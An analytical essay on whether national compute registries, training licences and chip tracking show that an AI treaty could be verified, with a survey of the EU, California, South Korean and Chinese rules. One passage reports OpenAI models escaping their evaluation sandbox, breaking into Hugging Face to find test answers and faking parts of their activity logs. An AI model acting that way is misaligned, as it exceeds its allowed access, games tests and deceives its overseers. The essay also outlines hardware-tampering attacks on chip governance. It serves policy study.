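# Whether national AI controls show that an AI treaty could be verified

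## What is the claim that national AI measures prove a treaty can be checked?

Many proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) start with national law. A government first registers large computing clusters on its territory, licenses the biggest AI projects and tracks the specialised chips they depend on. Other countries follow, and an agreement later links the national systems. One argument for this order is that once one country has shown it can monitor and police AI development at home, other governments have reason to think a treaty could be monitored and enforced too.

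Checking a treaty involves several abilities, and a national system can be good evidence for some of them but no evidence for others. It may still be right to infer from national measures that a treaty could be checked.

### Compute, chips and the words for checking

Developers build a modern AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does well at its task. The processing power needed to train or run a model is called compute. Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold rise. Compute on that scale comes from AI chips, specialised processors for this arithmetic that companies install by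 the thousand in data centres. A common measure of chip capacity is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia, or roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Data and algorithms matter too, but chips attract regulators because they are expensive, countable and made by very few firms. Belfield reports that many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

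Three national measures build on this. A compute registry is an official record of who holds AI chips or large clusters and where they are. A ministry can use it to see, for example, that a company runs 20,000 H100s at a particular address. A training licence is government permission that a developer must have before starting a training run above a set size. Chip tracking follows chips from factory to owner to site. For example, an inspector might check the serial numbers in a rack against the seller's invoices.

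Some existing laws impose duties based on the size of a training run. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes fuller controls. Developers would need a licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud providers and data centres would need one for any installation above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is about a hundred H100s, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

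Monitoring is collecting information about an activity, as when a meter logs a data centre's power draw. Verification is using that information to judge whether a party is keeping its commitments. For example, an analyst might check the log against the owner's statement that the site only runs finished models. Enforcement is acting against a party that breaks its commitments, as when a regulator withdraws a company's licence. The party being checked is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier.

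A prover's declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a company declares five clusters. The declaration is correct if all five are as the company described them, and complete if there is no sixth. A verifier can visit the five declared clusters but would have to find a sixth before visiting it. Most of the difficulty discussed below comes from finding undeclared clusters.

### A treaty to measure against

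Whether a national measure shows that a treaty could be checked depends on the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI regards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, as a likely cause of human extinction. The agreement would stop the United States, China and any other countries that joined from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, but their draft is still a useful standard for judging national measures because it is specific and strict.

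Article II bars parties from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. Training runs between 10²² FLOP and these ceilings need advance notice and approval. The limits are low, since training GPT-4 took about twenty times the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling.

Article V regulates chips because nobody can count FLOP by looking at a building. Any "covered chip cluster", a co-located or networked set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025), must be in a facility that its government has declared. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each government must submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and it must update the register at least every 90 days. The limit is 16 because, at the speed the drafters assume, sixteen H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two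 years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat who stays within the limit can therefore train small models quickly but forbidden ones only very slowly.

The inspection body, called the Coalition Technical Body, receives the registers, reviews the code and data for each notified run and coordinates on-site monitoring. It sits under an Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, decides by consensus and approves challenge inspections, meaning visits at short notice. Both countries also continue to use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so each country's officials would have to approve training runs in the other country. Even a well-run national licensing system does not test that arrangement.

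### What the proponents say

Plenty of people want to begin with national rules. They differ in what they expect those rules to do for a treaty.

In Belfield's detailed version of the sequence, companies first notify their government of the largest runs, later submit a risk assessment, and may one day have to wait for approval. Large data centres file usage reports, and auditors eventually visit them. An International AI Agency then harmonises and monitors the national regimes, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar exports of advanced chips to any state whose regime the agency has not certified. Belfield states that the domestic part assures a government that companies are not carrying out unsafe or secret runs on its territory.

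Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio's *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), published on the legal site Lawfare, takes a similar view of verification through features on the chips themselves. They wrote that if the technology proves feasible, it "might first arise at a national level", so that governments can know whether companies in their jurisdiction obey domestic rules. An international body could use the same tools later.

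*A Narrow Path*, a longer plan that ControlAI published in 2024, puts national controls before international ones. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately adopt institutions, laws and policies intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. These would ban AIs that improve other AIs and systems that can escape their environment, require models to stay within predictable bounds, and require a licence for models above a certain size. Independent national agencies would help enforce the rules. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from making the controls collapse. So the purpose of the national phase is to stop dangerous systems, and any effect on foreign opinion would be an added benefit.

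Anthony Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also starts with American rules. Under a later agreement, operators who already report their computation to a national agency would also report it to an international office, and after that the hardware would report to the office directly.

All of these arguments make the sound and fairly modest claim that national measures can supply parts of a system for verifying a treaty. Legal powers, trained inspectors and reporting channels have to exist before anyone can connect them across borders. The methods also overlap. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), covers treaties but notes that its techniques can serve domestic regulation too.

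A further claim is that national measures persuade other states, but the plans that need other states to join mostly rely on something else to bring them in. Belfield relies on those states' demand for chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, the United States announces a pause and signals that the pause may end if other countries do not take similar steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that they call hypothetical, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft retells it more briefly. On that path, the United States and China each begin by tracking chips at home, but the verification trials that later become the framework for all other countries are run jointly by the two.

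In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to arguing from example. He commits the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. His second step is coordination among companies in democracies, and his third is coordination with authoritarian governments. But he warns separately about the challenges of verifying compliance in the third step, which suggests he does not think the first step resolves them.

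None of these authors states the full claim, that a working national system shows other governments that a treaty could be monitored and enforced, so anyone who wants to test it has to piece it together from their work. At least one national measure made the opposite impression abroad. The Biden administration's order on AI required developers to report plans for very large training runs. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission objected that the order's provisions strengthened American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. This is thin evidence because it is only one complaint, though it came from an ally.

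### The argument in six steps

Assembled, the argument runs as follows. The conclusion needs every step.

1. The measure runs at home. A statute is not yet a demonstration. Somebody has to receive the declarations, chase the late ones, send people to the sites and keep the record current as chips move. The MIRI draft would have governments do this within 120 days and then every 90, which gives an idea of the tempo that a national registry would need to show.

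2. It detects what a treaty would ban. This can fail for the dullest of reasons, a mismatch of numbers. ControlAI's training licence starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, so a developer could carry out a run that the treaty forbids without needing a licence at all. The licence for data centres leaves a similar gap. An installation that performs just under 10¹⁷ useful operations per second stays below the line, and it would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten million seconds, or 116 days. ControlAI was not designing for this treaty, and higher thresholds spare a lot of harmless work. But a spotless record under those rules would leave the treaty's central ban untested.

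3. It still works when the checked party wants to hide. Honest companies that fill in forms are evidence about honest companies. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably so; at 1,000 they are unsure, and below 100 they expect real difficulty. Their cluster rule begins at 16. They also name a problem that no domestic registry meets: the cheat may be the government itself, quietly undermining the consolidation of chips that it claims to be carrying out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise, the main threat comes from sophisticated and well-resourced states.

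4. Outsiders can believe the results without learning secrets. Advisers to the UN put the first half plainly in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025): self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The second half is harder, since a foreign inspector in a data centre is also a foreign visitor to a data centre. The MIRI draft lets inspectors see training code and data under supervision and forbids them to carry storage devices out. Belfield describes a lighter method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a run that nobody has declared, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

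5. Other states could copy it. Aguirre wants signatories to hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. That asks for more than a translated statute. A scheme that works because Washington has legal power over Nvidia is of little use to a country that merely buys from Nvidia. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could move privately owned chips into monitored facilities through eminent domain, the power to take property for public use against compensation; every other party would have to find its own legal route.

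6. Breaches have consequences. ControlAI's regulator could revoke a licence, delete a system and pursue the developer in criminal court. Those powers stop at the border. A domestic regulator has authority over firms on its territory and limited reach beyond it, a point that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses to set domestic regulation apart from treaties. Against a state, the MIRI draft offers a dispute procedure, sanctions and in the extreme case cyber or military action. With a council of two that acts by consensus, punishing either member through the council looks difficult, so much would hang on what the other one was prepared to do alone.

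A national programme might do well on the first two steps and provide little evidence about the rest. That would still be useful because it would support the building-block argument, but it would hardly affect the argument from demonstration.

### Three things a demonstration can prove

People who call a national programme a "proof of concept" may have any of three concepts in mind.

One claim is that a verification technique works. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model with certain code on certain data. Engineers can re-run a sample of that computation and see whether they get the same result. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with an interest in the answer, reports that it is building a pilot of this kind on a rack of Nvidia chips. If the method catches a false declaration on a rack in one country, it should catch it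 on the same hardware in another, and a foreign laboratory can repeat the test.

Another claim is that an administration can run the technique across hundreds of sites for years, with ordinary staff and site owners who have other priorities. The evidence for this includes how many operators declared on time, how many errors inspectors found, what the programme cost, and what happened when someone refused to comply. The case for starting with national controls is strongest here, because a national programme can supply this evidence and a laboratory cannot. However, the evidence applies less well elsewhere, because it shows what one state managed with its own courts, budget and companies.

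The last is that a rival should trust the result. A programme run by one country can weaken that trust. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants Washington to fund research on verification, granted that American government involvement might lower foreign governments' confidence in the technology. IFP added that several governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to watch it, but that speed probably matters more. That may be the right choice, but it means accepting that the funding can improve the technology while reducing trust in it. IFP also proposes contests in which teams attack a verification system, though it concedes that no contest will match what a leading state's intelligence services would do against a real agreement.

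*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats verification as a way to make each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments. It calls for research that both sides trust and further testing to find arrangements that both would accept. A purely national registry could record every chip accurately and still not give the other country that confidence, if everyone able to confirm it worked for the government that compiled it.

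## How does checking companies at home differ from checking another government?

If a national AI regulator suspects that a company has an undeclared cluster, it can order the company to hand over its contracts. It can ask the tax office what hardware the company has written off, customs what it has imported, and the grid operator where the electricity went. It can also search a warehouse or question an engineer under threat of prosecution. If the regulator finds the cluster, a court can fine the company and, in some countries, jail its directors. Tax inspectors and competition authorities have long worked this way, and very little of the work requires knowledge of AI.

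Suppose a foreign inspectorate has the same suspicion about the same building. It has the access that the treaty grants, plus whatever its own government's satellites and spies can supply. Tax returns, customs entries and electricity bills would still help, but they would come from the government under inspection, which may own the cluster. If the cluster instead belongs to a company that works for the army, the officials who would normally help a regulator have orders to keep the inspectors out.

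Even a method that looks the same in both settings can work differently in each. The United Nations advisers list whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check AI developers. At home, the state protects an employee against an employer. Under a treaty, the employee may be passing a state secret to a foreign power, and the government that is supposed to protect the employee is the one the employee has accused.

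A treaty has to deal with both companies that evade a willing government and governments that break their word. A good domestic record is direct evidence that a government which wants to comply can make its companies comply. This matters because private companies do most frontier AI development. The record is less useful for judging whether a government would break the treaty itself.

### When the law does the work of detection

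The IFP report of August 2026 suggests that domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because governments can rely on the threat of legal action. But IFP expects that a reliable international agreement made today would require intrusive or aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not verify international rules on data-centre computations if they introduced them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. They based this on pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.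 So a government could perhaps enforce a rule on its own companies this year, but rival governments might need years before they could check each other's compliance with the same rule.

A legislature can make up for weak detection of companies by raising the penalty, but no one can do that to a nuclear-armed state. Suppose a hidden training run is worth $50 million to a company, and the fine for it is $1 billion. The fine deters the company if it thinks its chance of being caught is more than one in twenty. If the fine were only $100 million, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Real directors also fear prison and scandal, so a lower chance would be enough to deter them.

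Compliance with a national AI law is limited evidence that a treaty could be verified, because a domestic regulator can rely on courts and subpoenas. If every company in a country obeys a licensing law for five years, the regulator may have good tools for detecting breaches, or the companies may simply be afraid of the courts. The compliance record looks the same either way. To judge whether similar checks would work for a treaty, a foreign government would want to know how the regulator found any breaches, and whether it could have found them without a subpoena.

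### Twenty mechanisms, three kinds of cheat

Many proposals for replacing the subpoena rely on computing hardware. Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed these proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and sorted them into 20 mechanisms. Ansari rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (it needs engineering but no fundamental research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Ansari also assessed how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty with an inspection body, or self-regulation by industry. Seven examples follow.

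| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Providers report the chip-hours, power and network traffic that they already log for billing | Deployable now | Domestic regulation |
| Customer identity checks | Providers establish who is renting large amounts of compute, and for what | Near-term | Domestic regulation |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and stores | Deployable now | Treaty |
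| On-chip metering | Circuits on the chip count the operations it performs | Needs research and development | Treaty |
| Proof of training | The developer saves snapshots during training, and a verifier re-runs stretches between them | Needs research and development | Treaty |
| Hardware off-switches | The chip stops working unless it regularly receives a fresh authorisation | Needs research and development | Treaty |
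| Multiparty approval | A training run starts only after several governments have signed for it cryptographically | Speculative | Treaty |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms such as metering and off-switches, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

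The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The ratings are also not entirely consistent. The paper describes all the mechanisms best suited to domestic regulation as deployable or near-term, but elsewhere it lists one of them, attestation by secure areas on the chip, among those that still need research. This mechanism lets a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. The headline conclusion is also too broad. Of the six mechanisms Ansari names as the core of treaty verification, four need research and development, but physical inspection is ready now, and controls on the chip supply chain are ready or close to it. A treaty could begin with physical inspections if the states concerned allowed them.

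A method of metering chips that works at home can fail between governments, even when the task is identical. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, and a regulator could adapt them cheaply. But the chip's designers meant them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari therefore suggests using these counters only for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate. For international use, Ansari suggests a separate processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. A regulator could run the first design for a decade without a failure and still learn almost nothing about whether the second would survive an attack.

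How strong a mechanism has to be depends on who is trying to defeat it, and Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary. The lowest consists of companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting. They will mostly attack the software, perhaps by altering firmware, exploiting a flaw in the licence check or rearranging a training run to resemble other work. Existing techniques can in principle deal with these attacks. The middle tier consists of well-funded non-state groups that operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can attack some chips physically, for example by measuring tiny changes in power use to extract a secret key, or by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks its licence.

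States are the most capable adversaries. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can open a chip and rewire its circuits with a beam of ions. This is slow, and Ansari thinks doing it to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. A state could also tamper with the design or the factory so that every chip in a production run has the same hidden weakness. This is the larger danger, and domestic regulators don't have to plan for companies that can do it.

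Ansari concludes that treaty hardware has to make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and other non-state groups, while against states it has to leave traces that somebody can find later. Neither standard requires the hardware to be unbreakable. The IAEA thinks about its seals this way, and it seems the right standard to aim for. However, outsiders must be able to examine the chips, so verification through hardware still requires access.

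Methods that infer what chips are doing from signals such as power draw have a similar gap. Ansari reported 95% accuracy at recognising AI training in cooperative settings, and added in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested these methods against deliberate evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes such a test, in which accuracy fell once the developer tried to hide the training.

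### Why a state may refuse to be inspected

If inspectors are ready now, a treaty could use more of them and let them see more. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, greater access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. But the inspected state may have a good reason to refuse such access, even if it is keeping its promises.

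Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, worked this out in a formal model. One state could secretly arm, and the other can watch it, threaten it or offer it a deal. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, their condition for the first state to keep such a deal is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from a deal. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, since the deal collapses if the effort succeeds and becomes visible, or if it fails and the other side notices. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

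As a made-up example, assume a 10% chance of success, a cost of 1, a joint gain of 10 and a prize of 50. The temptation is then 4, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least one in three. If the prize is 80, the chance of detection must be at least two in three. A more decisive forbidden capability therefore requires better monitoring. Superintelligence would be a very large prize if it is anything like what its critics fear or its builders hope. The model is also somewhat favorable to an AI treaty because it assumes that success would become known, when a government could train a forbidden AI system and keep quiet about it.

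Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of detection the transparency requirement. It would never prevent an agreement on its own, because a state with nothing to lose by opening up could admit inspectors until the other side was satisfied, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is a second condition, the security requirement. What the inspectors learn must not give their government such a large military advantage that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both would prefer one.

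Governments have resisted arms inspections when they feared a rival could exploit the findings. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared exposing weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count from outside. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. During the Cold War, most agreements covered arms that each superpower could watch on its own, and the few that included inspections came when both judged the risk to be fairly mild.

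Some features of AI point to a mild trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer problems where the sites are large, few and controlled by civilian firms, as is true of many of today's biggest AI data centres. They expect more problems where the banned activity closely resembles a permitted one, and where the same site holds other secrets. A forbidden training run can use the same chips in the same hall as a permitted one, and the hall may also contain a company's most valuable models and, increasingly, military work. Satellites can see a data centre, but the treaty would limit what happens inside, and Harack and colleagues think that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations without cooperation.

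A government being inspected also has to consider whether the inspectors will share what they learn with intelligence agencies. An IFP report recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that American intelligence agencies focus on gathering information on Chinese AI regulators, laboratory executives and research leads. Both recommendations may be sensible, and the second would help find undeclared data centres. But a Chinese official who read both would have reason to be careful about whom to admit to a data centre, and American officials would have the same concern about Chinese inspectors.

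Domestic regulators hardly face the problem of checking compliance without learning secrets. Companies dislike showing their secrets to officials, but the regulator is not a competitor, confidentiality laws bind its staff, and the company cannot refuse. A national programme can therefore run for years on a degree of access that no foreign rival would get, so it does not test whether outsiders could believe the results without learning secrets.

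Some of the trade-off may yield to engineering. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, together with a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust, where they could check sensitive computations without exposing them. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A national licensing authority could do that with ordinary planning powers, by steering military computing and commercial AI into different buildings. It would be a modest contribution, but it would make later inspections less dangerous to accept, which few other domestic measures do. (The military buildings would still need some other form of checking.)

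Politics can also change what a state will tolerate. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to the summary on New Books Network, describes how uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible. If that is right, the timing of an AI treaty may depend on events that have little to do with how well any registry works.

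### What carries over anyway

People who work on verification tend not to worry much about the difference between domestic and international use, with some justification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, treats regulations and agreements as uses for the same devices. The MIRI report on verification mechanisms adds that early work could be crucial even if only domestic regulation is needed.

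MIRI's researchers had cheating by states in mind, and they left domestic regulation and weaker adversaries to future work. A safeguard that stops an intelligence service will also stop a start-up. But the argument that national controls show a treaty could be verified assumes that what works on companies will work on states, and the overlap between the tools does not show that.

Checking companies at home is more convincing as practice for verifying a treaty than as proof that a treaty could be verified. IFP reports that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A single national inspectorate of ordinary size would employ more than that, and its staff would learn things they couldn't learn in a laboratory, such as how operators label their racks, how often an honest inventory is wrong, and how long it takes to count 20,000 chips.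 Harack and colleagues list gradual implementation and learning by iteration among their best practices for verification. Ansari wants governments to start coordinating standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security now, so that the institutions exist when better hardware arrives.

National law could also bring that hardware into use sooner, because a government with authority over a major chip designer could require tamper-evident meters in new chips long before any treaty existed. Starting early would help if replacing old chips takes four years. The meters would also give foreign governments something to examine that did not depend on American or Chinese courts.

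All this secures the first of the six steps, that the measure runs at home. It also helps detect what a treaty would ban, if the national thresholds are low enough, and shared standards make it easier for other states to copy the system. It does much less for the remaining steps, because trained staff and good forms do not show that the system can catch a state that is hiding something, that a rival can safely believe the results, or that anyone will act on a breach.

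Ansari is more hopeful about the sequence, and describes domestic regulation, bilateral enforcement and a multilateral treaty as layers that each support the next. The paper compares this to nuclear governance, which it says began with American-Soviet agreements and then widened into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it starts with deals between rivals, so it doesn't show whether domestic regulation leads to them. Also, the first big bilateral limits on strategic weapons came in 1972, four years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

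A domestic trial could come closer to treaty conditions if it did not rely on subpoenas. IFP suggests that AI companies might use verification technology on each other, for instance to confirm that none of them is training on dangerous virology data, without sharing their data. Like rival governments, these companies distrust each other, have secrets to protect and cannot search each other's offices. Although they are subject to the same courts and have no armies, a method that satisfied them would give a foreign government better evidence that a treaty could be verified than a clean record of filings with a ministry would.

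### Can a regulator be independent of its own government?

A national record can convince outsiders only if the agency that kept it was free to include embarrassing findings. Sceptics doubt that a Chinese AI regulator would have that freedom, because the Communist Party has power over the regulator, the courts and the big companies. In their view, a Chinese registry would contain only what the leadership wanted Washington to see.

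China's civil nuclear industry offers a partial answer, because China has built a technical regulator for this strategic, largely state-owned industry and has let outsiders examine how it works. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, founded in 1984, licenses and inspects the reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, China's cabinet halted approvals of new plants and ordered safety checks on existing ones. The IAEA sent teams of foreign specialists to review the regulator in 2010 and 2016.

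But the order to halt came from the top of the government, which suggests that the leadership took safety seriously and gives little evidence that the regulator could have defied it. China's leaders had good reason to want safe reactors, since a meltdown would hurt China first. The regulator also covers only civil nuclear activity, and nobody relies on it for information about the weapons programme. How well the example applies to AI depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the systems a treaty would ban. If they come to see superintelligence as a danger to whoever builds it, they would want an honest regulator for their own sake, much as they do for reactors. If they see it mainly as a source of power, the weapons programme is the better comparison, and a civil regulator's good reputation would offer little reassurance.

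The same doubt applies to American reports. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's hub for AI expertise, to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to work with the intelligence agencies. Those ties would make the Center more effective at home, but they would also give Beijing a reason to read its reports about American laboratories as statements by the American government.

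A regulator's independence from its own government matters less where foreign inspectors can see for themselves, as they could at declared sites under MIRI's draft treaty. At undeclared sites, the other side would have to rely on its own intelligence or on a regulator that answers to the suspected government.

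## What have national reporting and licensing rules for AI shown so far?

By December 2026, the European Union, California, South Korea and China all had binding rules for developers of advanced AI, and the American federal government was running an unpublished arrangement that works much like a licence. None of the published rules requires developers to ask permission before a training run. Where governments can refuse permission, that power applies to releasing a model. The MIRI draft treaty would ban the training itself, so these regimes are relevant to its central rule mainly because of what they require developers to report.

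| Rules | Whom they cover | What the government receives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks, serious incidents, documentation on request | In force; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical incidents within 15 days, regular risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
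| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Safety duties for systems above 10²⁶ FLOP | Results of risk assessments | In force since January 2026; fines on hold |
| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could sway opinion, whatever their compute | Algorithm filing and security assessment | In force since August 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and very large clusters | Training plans, test results, cluster locations | Revoked in January 2025 |
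| US framework of 2026 | "Covered frontier models" | Access to a model up to 30 days before release | Operating; text unpublished |

### Europe and California

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most complete set of powers. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is safe despite its size. It must also test the model, report serious incidents and keep documentation that includes the training compute. The Commission's AI Office can demand the documents, evaluate the model and have it restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

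Those enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, so there is very little record to judge. One promising feature is that a case can begin without the developer's own filing, because the Act lets a scientific panel alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market and excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes, which is probably where a government that wanted to hide a training run would hide it.

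California's law has had a harder first year. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, according to Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A company with a hidden run worth $50 million, as in the earlier example, could treat one such fine as a business expense.

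The law's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a popular repository of AI tools, to look for the answers to the test. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED explains that the duty to report covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

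So OpenAI may have complied with the law while California learned nothing through it. The public found out because the two companies chose to speak. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

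It can be hard to settle whether a company has broken these rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this and says the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous, Fortune reported (Nolan 2026). Such disputes are likely because California holds each company to a framework that the company wrote itself. Treaty partners would need a single text that meant the same thing for every laboratory.

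Outsiders will see little of what the companies file. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the copies sent to the governor and legislature may leave out whatever a company calls a trade secret. The state's first summary of incidents is due in 2027.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This is the best evidence so far that one jurisdiction's AI rules encourage another's, but it covers only friendly states. New York did not have to consider whether California was secretly arming, and the same few companies are subject to both states' rules.

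California's SB 813, which passed the legislature on 30 August 2026, would have a state agency certify independent organisations to test frontier models, with a deadline of 1 January 2028. Under the bill as passed, there would be no certified verifiers for the next year. Governor Gavin Newsom has also released recommendations that include an AI "kill switch", according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

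The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face hack shows why certification might help. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were able to carry it out because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the failure. Stan adds that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the family involved in the attack. The researchers still found a good deal, including that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But a party to an arms treaty would not accept these terms for inspecting a rival.

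### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, as TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) notes. Its implementing decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as California's. Developers above it must assess and manage risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can investigate suspected violations. The ministry has promised at least a year without fines, and the largest fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, so the first year's filings will provide little evidence of what happens when a developer refuses to comply.

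China's system has run the longest. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. The assessment is largely about content, and its technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes pre-release vetting, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens may use.

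Hundreds of services have gone through this process, so China has shown that it can make a large and competitive industry submit its products before release. Most governments have not shown this. However, the filing rules would leave wide gaps if used for a treaty. They have no compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, such as an army laboratory or a company that keeps its best model in-house.

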